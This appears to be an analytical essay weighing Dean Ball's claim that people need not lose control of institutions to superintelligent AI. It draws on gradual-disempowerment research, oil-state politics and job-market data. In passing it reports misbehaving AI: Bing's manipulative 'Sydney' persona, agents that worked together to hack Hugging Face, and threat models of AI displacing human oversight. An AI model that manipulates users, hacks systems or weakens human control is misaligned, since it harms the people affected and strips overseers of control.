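People who resign in protest or call for a slowdown act as though the future is still open. Pachocki's request makes sense only if companies can still choose how fast to go. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who fears that people will gradually lose their influence over institutions, also rejects the idea that this must happen. Ball has more in common with these people than his attack on the industry's mood suggests. In the blog's launch post, he wrote that people are right to worry about superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control.

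Ball accurately describes the remaining group, the resigned. The clearest example is Teslo's lab employee, who saw no other option for humanity once superintelligence arrived. A person can also be both resigned and afraid. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) quotes the unnamed scientific director of a major AI institution, who said that nobody yet knows how to control AI smarter than people, "yet we collectively race forward". The director might mean that the race cannot be stopped, or might be complaining that nobody has tried hard enough to stop it.

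The industry seems to share a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and much of it shares a worry about competition. A shared belief that people will inevitably lose control over the direction of society is harder to find. That belief may be widespread among employees who never speak in public, as Ball implies, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal and includes his own impression.

### Can an OpenAI employee make this argument?

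Ball denies that people must give up control when superintelligence comes, but not that superintelligence is inevitable. One objection is that he cannot credibly deny its inevitability because he works for a company that is trying to build it. As it stands, this objection does not address his claim, and he can consistently help to build a powerful machine while insisting that people should keep control of it.

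The objection is stronger as a claim about bias. OpenAI benefits if the public believes superintelligence and human self-government can coexist, because people who believe this have less reason to demand a halt. Ball's argument provides that reassurance, and the remarks the Crimson quoted contain no call to slow down. His preference for narrow, modest collective action also suits a company facing new regulation.

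Ball held the essay's main views before OpenAI paid him, and there is no sign that he changed them to fit his employer. In an interview with Wiblin in December 2025, more than six months before he took the job, he forecast superintelligence and warned about the power of AI companies. He also defended a limited role for the state, saying that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

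Ball's consistency does not rule out OpenAI's influence, because a company can shape public debate by choosing whom to hire. OpenAI had good reason to choose a writer whose sincere opinions it could accept. Ball may write exactly what he would have written anywhere, but OpenAI probably would not have offered the job to a writer who had concluded that it should stop training larger models.

Still, some of what Ball and his colleagues publish is awkward for OpenAI. Ball wrote in August that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic architecture of society, and OpenAI is among the few companies that might gain such control. Pachocki, a much more senior employee, questioned the pace of the whole industry in his essay. Statements that go against an employer's interest deserve more trust than those that serve it, and these suggest that OpenAI tolerates a fair amount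 of candour.

Arguments from motive are also too easy to make in this field. When Coxon issued his warning, critics argued the reverse, that frightening the public serves the labs because fear brings regulation that only rich incumbents can afford. Ough quotes Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab, calling the affair a "psy op". If both alarm and reassurance from lab employees serve the labs, a reader cannot use the speaker's job to judge which is true.

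Ball's job at OpenAI lends more weight to some of his claims than to others. It makes him a better witness to what insiders silently believe, because he has colleagues whose unguarded conversation outsiders never hear. However, he had been there for less than four months when he spoke at Harvard, and OpenAI is only one company in the industry. His job also helps him judge whether machines will displace people, since he learns early what new systems can do, but it gives him no special authority on how voters, courts and competitors will respond. It makes his moral claim, that people should not forfeit their primacy, neither stronger nor weaker.

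The most uncomfortable fact for Ball is that Altman, his own chief executive, wants OpenAI to be the first big AI-run company. Ball worries about what would follow if such companies won. Altman's goal doesn't refute Ball's argument, and Ball may well be arguing against him. But Ball tells people that they can choose to keep control, and OpenAI has far more say in that choice than the students he was addressing. Readers can reasonably ask what Ball thinks OpenAI should refuse to build or automate.

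### Reactions since publication

The essay seems to have drawn little published response in its first two and a half weeks. Mowshowitz gave it a one-line summary in his newsletter the day after it appeared. OpenAI published a statement on human control on 30 November. The next day Time published an opinion piece on the same question, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, in which Marshall (2026) wrote that the world is approaching a point where key decisions "could be transferred from humans to machines". The word "could" leaves room for people to refuse. At least on this subject, the supposed silence was ending by early December, and the people speaking up were mostly arguing for human control.

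## Why might people lose control of their institutions without any revolt by machines?

The silent consensus could be right even if few people in the industry believe it. The best argument for it comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments through countless ordinary decisions to let AI do a job that it does better or more cheaply. This could happen without a rebellious superintelligence or any official who wants machines to rule, and even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They call this process gradual disempowerment and think it could end as badly as a sudden takeover, in human extinction or something close to it. David Duvenaud, one of the six authors, nevertheless denies that it has to happen.

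### Institutions that need people

Institutions serve people fairly well now, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence protects people without anyone intending it, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

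Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the US economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, people would no longer get money that way.

Governments have depended on people in a similar way. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police. Rulers who wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

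Once machines can do these jobs, governments and companies have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. Crime falls and public services improve. Politicians still win elections, but they ask AI systems what to enact, how to draft it and what the existing law means. Such a country would look healthy on most published government measures. In the more severe result, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems put those resources to more profitable use.

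The argument depends heavily on how much of people's good treatment today comes from being needed. Rich democracies spend large sums on pensioners and people with severe disabilities, though they mostly do without their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people vote and have relatives who work, so they get influence through others who are needed. There has never been a society in which no one's labour mattered, so nobody can settle the point by looking at one. Laws, habits and moral beliefs might keep institutions serving people for generations after they were no longer needed, or might weaken within a decade.

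### Culture without human carriers

The same reasoning applies to culture, though less obviously. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competitors that survive by spreading from person to person. Many harmful ideas spread, but a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community, which limited the harm. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a belief could spread widely because machines pass it on easily, regardless of its effect on people.

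Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and that text entered the training data for later models. Other companies' models will now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and people spread the story because it amused or alarmed them, so it is weak evidence that culture can run without human interest. But it does show that a pattern can pass from a machine into culture and then into other machines.

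*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests that before people have to compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people on those teams adopt the AI's judgements, and the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even though every piece of it has a person's name on it. The study treats only some deference as harmful. A person loses nothing important by following an AI's advice on a tax return, but they do lose something if they come away with a distorted view of reality or with values that are not really their own.

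The history of colonised peoples illustrates both the mild and the severe outcome. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, uses colonialism's devastation of Indigenous societies as the closest precedent for a much worse scenario, in which AI concentrates the global economy, breaks democratic institutions and makes human productivity collapse. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do enormous harm.

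In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with the rule of law, universities and a free press, even without misuse. This is a far stronger claim than gradual disempowerment requires. A court could use AI successfully for years, and citizens could still lose influence over the court if nobody there needed their cooperation anymore.

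### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using healthy institutions to repair damaged ones may only move the problem. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and a government taxes the profits and gives everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on its payments. They lose a way to put pressure on the government, which can now use the payments to put pressure on them. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from AI-generated propaganda also gains more power over what they may read.

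Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and attitudes in harmful ways. A company that gains from replacing its staff with AI will have similar reasons to lobby for weaker rules, and each success will give it more money to lobby with. Its competitors have the same incentives, so it does not need to conspire with anyone.

These examples show that the protections can fail, but not that they must. A government could make the income a constitutional right that no minister could take away. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if failures spread faster than people can correct them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they have no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and say that nobody else does either.

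### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly fight back. In his view, the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse. He expects others to work against the problem, as people notice what is happening, organise and resist. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now threatened are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička imagines political conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it.

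He also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union has a strong tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. A global and permanent loss of control would require all of these systems to fail.

Jedlička is right that a passive population is unrealistic. But he concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites and later machine-breakers was often short-lived, and his better example, the writers' strike, supports the theory he is attacking. The strike put pressure on studios because they needed writers. People whose work nobody needs can't apply that pressure by striking. They can only demonstrate, and an automated police force might predict and break up a demonstration. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments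 still depend on the people resisting, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. Differences between countries could give people more time to resist, although Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push slower countries to catch up.

The loss would also have to be permanent to count as the kind of catastrophe they fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. A tax office that uses AI for every assessment meets neither condition if parliament can order it to stop and there are staff who can do the work without AI. If the last people who understood the system retired years ago, parliament may have the legal power to stop it but be unable to do so in practice.

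*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a more hopeful account of how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. This helps if people mainly care about results such as health and safety, but less if they also care about self-government, as Ball does.

### Ball's version: soldiers, officials and taxpayers

In his August launch post, Ball made a narrower, more political argument, quoting the philosopher David Hume's observation that rulers have "nothing to support them but [popular] opinion". A ruler needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to fund it. Each of these groups can withdraw its cooperation, so rulers have had to bargain with society. Ball warned that autonomous systems could soon replace the soldiers, that software could do much of the officials' work, and that revenue from data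 centres could replace taxes on human labour. Ordinary people might then have little or no say in the bargain.

Suppose the president of a republic of ten million people loses an election and refuses to leave office. Crowds fill the capital, and the president orders the army to clear the streets. Today, a general might refuse, or the troops might go home because their cousins are in the crowd. Either refusal could end the presidency by evening. Once the army is automated, the president can send armed drones and driverless vehicles instead. If the general resigns, the president loses an adviser but can still clear the streets.

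The president also needs false election results, arrest warrants and a court ruling. At present, an election officer can decline to sign, a clerk can leak the order to a newspaper, and a judge can throw out the case. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes a liberal state as depending on this capacity for internal resistance. Such resistance is less visible than a mutiny and probably more common. If AI agents process the paperwork, a principled clerk's resignation delays nothing. One attraction of AI for governments, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that a system they successfully control will not build its own power base or defy them on grounds of conscience.

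Finally, the citizens stop work and withhold their taxes. In today's republic, the treasury runs short within months, the president cannot pay the army, and soldiers start to desert. After automation, the data centres keep running and the companies that own them keep paying taxes, so the president can still pay the army when the strikers' savings run out.

The three refusals used to strengthen one another, and the president needs automation in all three places to be fully safe. The army matters most, because a ruler with obedient military machines can force people to work and pay, whereas a ruler with plenty of money and no loyal soldiers may quickly lose power. Partial automation could even give the people who remain more power. If machines do nine-tenths of the army's work but cannot run without a few hundred technicians, those technicians can stop the machines by refusing to work, which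 is more power than any infantry battalion ever had.

Automation would therefore change whom the president has to bargain with before it ended the need to bargain. The president would depend on engineers, the companies that supply the AI, and foreign governments that control the chip supply. None of them has to represent the ten million. Ball's warning is strongest in this form, because a ruler who still has to satisfy three companies and one ally can safely ignore almost everyone else.

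Ball and Kulveit's group fear different outcomes. Ball's imagined republic still has a human ruler, but Kulveit and colleagues think nobody may end up in charge, because leaders depend on advice they cannot check from systems they cannot replace. The first outcome can lead to the second, because a president who gets rid of every human subordinate who could refuse an order also loses everyone who could explain what the machines are doing.

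Ball's August post contains much of the best case for the belief he rejects in October. He thinks people can still avoid losing their bargaining power, but he does not want to rely on constitutional text to protect it. He borrowed James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written guarantees with no power behind them, and wrote that people can lose their agency even if a document says they are free.

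### What oil states suggest

Some governments with oil have needed very little tax from their citizens, though none has yet replaced its taxpayers' money with income from data centres. Political scientists call these oil-funded governments rentier states because they live on rents, or income from a resource rather than from their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use them as their main real-world example, arguing that people who pay no tax take less part in politics and that the government can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

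The best-known test is the political scientist Michael Ross's 2001 article "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?", which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and spending high, which reduced demands for accountability. They could also spend more on internal security. And their countries could grow rich without the changes in education and work that usually strengthen demands for democracy.

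Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this research in their 2011 paper "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" They argued that comparisons between countries are misleading, because oil producers often differed from other countries long before anyone found oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, may be less democratic than Denmark for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on its resources. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

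Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy, but only since the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took most of the profits. Governments in many developing countries then seized control of the industry, and the money began to reach the rulers. This plausibly reconciles the two findings, because oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But Ross and Andersen fitted this explanation to the data after the challenge, so it deserves some caution.

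The research moderately supports Ball's argument, with two qualifications. First, the damage appears mainly as dictatorships that last longer, and much less clearly as established democracies that collapse. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and is still one. Citizens of rich democracies may therefore have more protection than the rentier comparison implies, if their institutions are strong before the new revenue arrives. Second, if a handful of American companies collect the profits from AI, most other governments will still depend on taxing their own people, who may be poorer.

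Oil states are also a limited test of what AI might do. Oil revenue can replace taxpayers, but even the richest oil monarchies have had to recruit soldiers and clerks. AI might replace all three groups. If ending a government's dependence on one group does measurable harm, ending its dependence on all three would probably do more, but this is an extrapolation.

### Can machines run a bureaucracy at all?

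The imagined president's plan works only if AI can do the officials' jobs. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, deny that it can do them in the way enthusiasts promise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they describe AI as a tool for organising relations between people, like markets and bureaucracies. All three work by simplifying. A price, a census category and a language model each leave out most of what they describe. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, compares the result to a "lossy JPG", an image file that saves space by discarding detail.

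Farrell and Shalizi quote some of Ball's earlier remarks as examples of the thinking they oppose. In March 2025, shortly before he joined the White House, Ball wrote that managers would be able to say "jump" and up to millions of agents would answer "how high?". He noted that this might give a president absolute control of the executive branch. In spring 2026, New York Magazine reported him as saying that "future institutions will be machinic" and predicting "AI as governments". About half a year later, he told Harvard that he despised the silent consensus. He may have been forecasting in the spring, not approving. Even so, "AI as governments" is hard to reconcile with his August principles, and it makes his record less consistent than his interviews suggest.

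Farrell and Shalizi's main objection concerns goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, the US Works Progress Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. No calculation could show the right balance, because people disagreed about what mattered. Officials at every level face smaller versions of these choices and settle many of them by adjusting to one another without orders from the top. A machine that optimises a target cannot make these choices for them, because the difficult part is choosing the target.

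They also argue that statistical models perform well on average by sacrificing accuracy on unusual cases. An official who meets a strange case can use it to rethink what a rule means, whereas an algorithm may apply its existing categories with false confidence. Dictators face a further problem, because repression discourages people from showing dissent and so deprives an AI system of the data it would need to predict dissent. Subordinates can corrupt the data too. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, so the central government took grain that people needed to eat, and more than 30 million starved. If party leaders now relied on AI-written reports, local officials would learn to plant flattering documents for the AI to read.

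A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument can accept much of this. People also have no formula for comparing goals that can't be measured on a common scale. They settle for something tolerable, and an AI system could do the same, perhaps by negotiating with other AI systems. The choice would still be political, which is why it matters whether people make it. The point about unusual cases also looks weaker than it did in May, because agents now improvise when something blocks them, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's July test.

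The more damaging reply is that a ruler does not need a good bureaucracy. Our imagined president would accept clumsy administration from machines that never refuse an order. Mao stayed in power even though his government was catastrophically misinformed. Farrell and Shalizi show that replacing officials with AI would probably lead to bad government, but bad government would not prevent the people from losing control.

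In a companion post, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), Farrell contrasts two kinds of reformers who complain about slow government. Some, including the people behind DOGE (Elon Musk's campaign to cut the US federal workforce), want officials to answer mainly to the leader. Others want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. AI could help either group, but only the DOGE approach removes the ability to refuse that protected the imagined republic.

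Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI might strengthen central officials, but their "own hesitant bet" is that AI-assisted bureaucracy will prove harder to control than either critics fear or supporters hope. They expect more political conflict over it, which makes it less likely that people will lose power smoothly. But they also expect citizens to struggle to explain what is being done to them. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain dealers sorted wheat into a few crude grades, and the owners of the grain elevators profited by mixing good wheat with bad until the mixture just met the better grade. Farmers knew they were losing money, but found it hard to organise against a system they could barely describe. Citizens who deal with an AI-run agency may likewise have a vote and know they have been wronged, but not know whom to blame.

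## Does the job market show that displacement is slower than expected?

The faster AI replaces people, the less time they have to prevent such a loss of influence. Ball's evidence about the speed comes from the job market. In the lecture, as The Harvard Crimson reported, he guessed that if believers in the silent consensus had learned five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have expected far more people to be out of work than are now. Ball concludes that they overestimated the speed of displacement. That follows only if they did expect mass joblessness and joblessness is in fact low, and even then it could rise later.

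### What forecasters wrote down

Few forecasts from five or ten years before the lecture (2021 or 2016) are precise enough to check. The most famous number comes from an older paper, *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated 702 occupations and put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated which jobs machines could technically take over and did not try to predict how many they would, but newspapers often reported the number as a forecast of mass unemployment.

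Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, came closer to Ball's imagined believer in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton inferred the end of the profession from what the software would be able to do, which is the step Ball thinks believers get wrong.

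Sam Altman made a similar forecast in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He expected computer programs to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and they now do both. He also expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero once sufficiently powerful AI joined the workforce. Prices have not fallen that way, but he gave no date, so he could still answer that AI is not yet powerful enough.

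The clearest recent forecast runs to 2030, so it cannot have failed yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) records Dario Amodei's prediction in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had a more immediate fear that this year's graduates "could see the highest unemployment rate among them in years", as quoted in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026).

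Ball's guess about past believers is plausible, but a few remarks by prominent people are weak evidence for it. A proper test would have been a survey in 2016 asking people to estimate the unemployment rate in a world with today's systems. Without one, Ball can show that some people were too quick to infer job losses from AI capabilities, but not that most believers would have been.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

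The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed one set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or assist with, and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

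They found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 is 19 percent less than 110). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

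This gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use AI mainly to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. One possible explanation is that AI is good at applying knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and worse at reproducing what people learn on the job.

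Critics have other explanations. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations and found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

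But the employment gap for young workers shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that after they improved their data, estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

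Both Ball and a believer in the consensus can cite these results. Ball can point out that after almost four years of language models, these firms employ more people in total than before. The believer can answer that displacement would probably start with people who do not yet have a job.

### Low unemployment in a shrinking workforce

The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, the same as at the start of 2025, after rising to about 4.5 percent by the end of 2025. This supports Ball's point about joblessness, but Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, explains why the rate makes the job market look stronger than it is. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November and gained an average of only 47,000 a month over three months. Unemployment fell anyway because the labour force has been shrinking since January 2025, as older workers retire and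 fewer immigrants arrive.

For decades, the country needed about 100,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady. Current estimates range from 77,000 to slightly below zero. If the old number still applied, hiring at the recent pace would each year leave about 640,000 more people without work and raise the unemployment rate by nearly 0.4 percentage points. That would be worse than today's job market but far from mass joblessness. Demographic change therefore makes Ball's evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, but he would still have evidence without that change.

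Fink's fear about graduates did not come true in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no spike in 2026 and no significant rise relative to either group. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking raised the graduates' unemployment rate by almost two percentage points but did not change that result.

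These findings conflict less than they first seem to. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would record a loss in an exposed occupation, but Fairlie and Wu would not, because the graduate is not unemployed. This matters for Ball's argument because AI can push people out of the work they trained for without raising joblessness, which is his measure. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) also suggests some strain. It reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but that in most age and education groups, a larger share of the unemployed have been looking for work for at least six months than before the pandemic.

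France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Actu Alt Plus' *L'IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) puts the fall in the most exposed occupations at 28 percent, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet firms that report heavy use of AI do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. One reason is that fewer people are leaving their jobs, so a firm can hire less and stay the same size.

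### What the systems can do by themselves

Employment has changed more slowly than the technology. METR, which helped to analyse the Hugging Face incident, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

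If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown nearly sevenfold between July 2025 and June 2026. Over the same eleven months, the shortfall among young American workers rose from 15 to 19 percent. The two quantities have different units, and nobody should expect them to grow at the same rate, but the contrast is the strongest support for Ball's claim that greater AI capability does not quickly displace workers.

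The same evaluation partly explains this. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, Newsroom America reported. Models were asked to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that works best when a computer can check each answer. They cannot easily do the same for decisions whose results take years to appear, such as which line of research to pursue. Most jobs include both work that a computer can check and work that requires judgement.

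### Why a capable machine may replace nobody

A time horizon describes success on half of the attempts, while an employer usually needs much better. Suppose a job consists of 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before. An AI agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and cannot fix its mistakes, will finish the whole job correctly only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The agent may save a worker several hours a day, but the employer still needs someone who understands the work well enough to find the errors.

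Companies must also find uses for AI. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026, and 67 percent of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, Genre and Parpais (2026) report in *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises*. Most of that use was limited or experimental. Only 31 percent of the firms using it had already seen a gain in productivity, and 38 percent of firms named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to going further. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot counts as a user of AI in the statistics, but it may not have changed how it works.

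Where AI does raise productivity, it can increase or reduce employment. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the change in what a firm needs particular workers to do from the growth that comes with higher productivity across the firm. An architecture practice that drafts plans in half the time needs fewer hours of drafting per building, but it may still hire another architect if its lower prices attract enough new clients.

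Law and trust slow displacement further. A hospital may need a licensed doctor to sign a diagnosis even if a machine made it, and a court holds a lawyer responsible for a filing that an AI agent wrote. Clients may prefer a person even where the law doesn't require one. If these rules and preferences change, the protection they give workers could fade gradually or end in a single legislative session.

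Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, illustrates how large the gap between ability and displacement can be. Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, with a staff of about 35. He now thinks that ten people with AI could do most of what the council did then. When he said earlier that he would, with regret, choose today's AI systems over 20 staff members, colleagues reacted mostly negatively. But he distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do next, and he worries about young economists who learn their profession by doing the work that AI could take over. An office that replaced all its junior staff might do well for a decade but then have no one able to succeed its senior staff.

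### Organisations that change slowly, or agents that don't need them

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan build a theory around these obstacles in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

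The history of electrification partly supports this. Factory owners could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors. Replacing the steam engine in the basement with an electric motor had changed little. Similarly, a bank that uses AI agents to fill in forms faster will gain less than one that works out which forms it no longer needs.

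The labour economist Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, likewise expects the overall change to take years and probably decades. He imagines a long series of staggered transitions, some rapid and very unpleasant for the people involved, but he doubts that AI will cause persistent mass unemployment.

The theory depends on organisations remaining the bottleneck. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent may be able to redesign an office by reading the old procedures, writing software to replace them and training the remaining staff. A company that refuses to change may also lose its customers to a new one that never had the old procedures. The pace of displacement would then depend on how easily new companies can enter the market, and it may be much faster than the pace at which old ones reform.

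In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) offer the best-developed reason to expect a break in the trend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Alex Imas directs research on its economics at Google DeepMind, which Shane Legg co-founded. Imas, Koh and Legg agree that the economy has changed remarkably little, but attribute this to the kind of ability AI has gained so far. They distinguish competence, or skill at particular tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability of agents to work together. Most tests measure competence. They argue that the visible transformation may come when coordination crosses a threshold, because companies, rather than single agents, compete in an economy.

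Their argument builds on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of why firms exist. Coase argued that employers hire staff because giving instructions is often cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task. But managing people gets harder as a firm grows, and beyond some size buying from outside is cheaper. In a note introducing the essay, Imas calls this limit the "Coasian ceiling" and suggests that AI could break it. If a thousand AI agents could share information and divide up work without meetings, misunderstandings or office politics, a firm might grow far larger than human managers could coordinate.

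The earlier illustration shows how steady progress could produce an abrupt result. If 20 agents each do one step of a job, and each step is 95 percent reliable, they finish 36 percent of jobs correctly. At 99 percent they finish 82 percent, and at 99.5 percent they finish 90 percent. An improvement of less than five percentage points per step turns a team that usually fails into one that an employer might leave unsupervised. Employment could therefore stay almost flat through years of improvement, then fall quickly once supervising the agents costs less than employing the people they replace.

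Even if agents cross a threshold in ability, employment might not change suddenly. Companies would have to notice the change, trust the agents and get legal permission to use them, all of which takes time, as Kapoor and colleagues describe. The disagreement is mainly about whether well-coordinated agents would have to fit into existing organisations or could form new ones, including companies with no human managers. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents built on one another's discoveries, suggests that agents can already coordinate to some extent, though working together to hack a platform is much easier than running a business.

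### How far should a calm job market change anyone's mind?

Probability theory gives a way to weigh Ball's evidence. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that some years ago a person gave fast displacement a 70 percent chance and slow displacement 30 percent. She thought unemployment as low as today's had a 20 percent chance if displacement was fast and an 80 percent chance if it was slow.

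When she sees that joblessness is low, she can use Bayes' rule to revise her belief. She multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing low joblessness in that case, which gives 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 for fast displacement and 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for slow. Her belief in fast displacement falls from 70 percent to 0.14 divided by the total of 0.38, or about 37 percent. This single fact about the job market is enough to make her think slow displacement is more likely, as Ball would hope.

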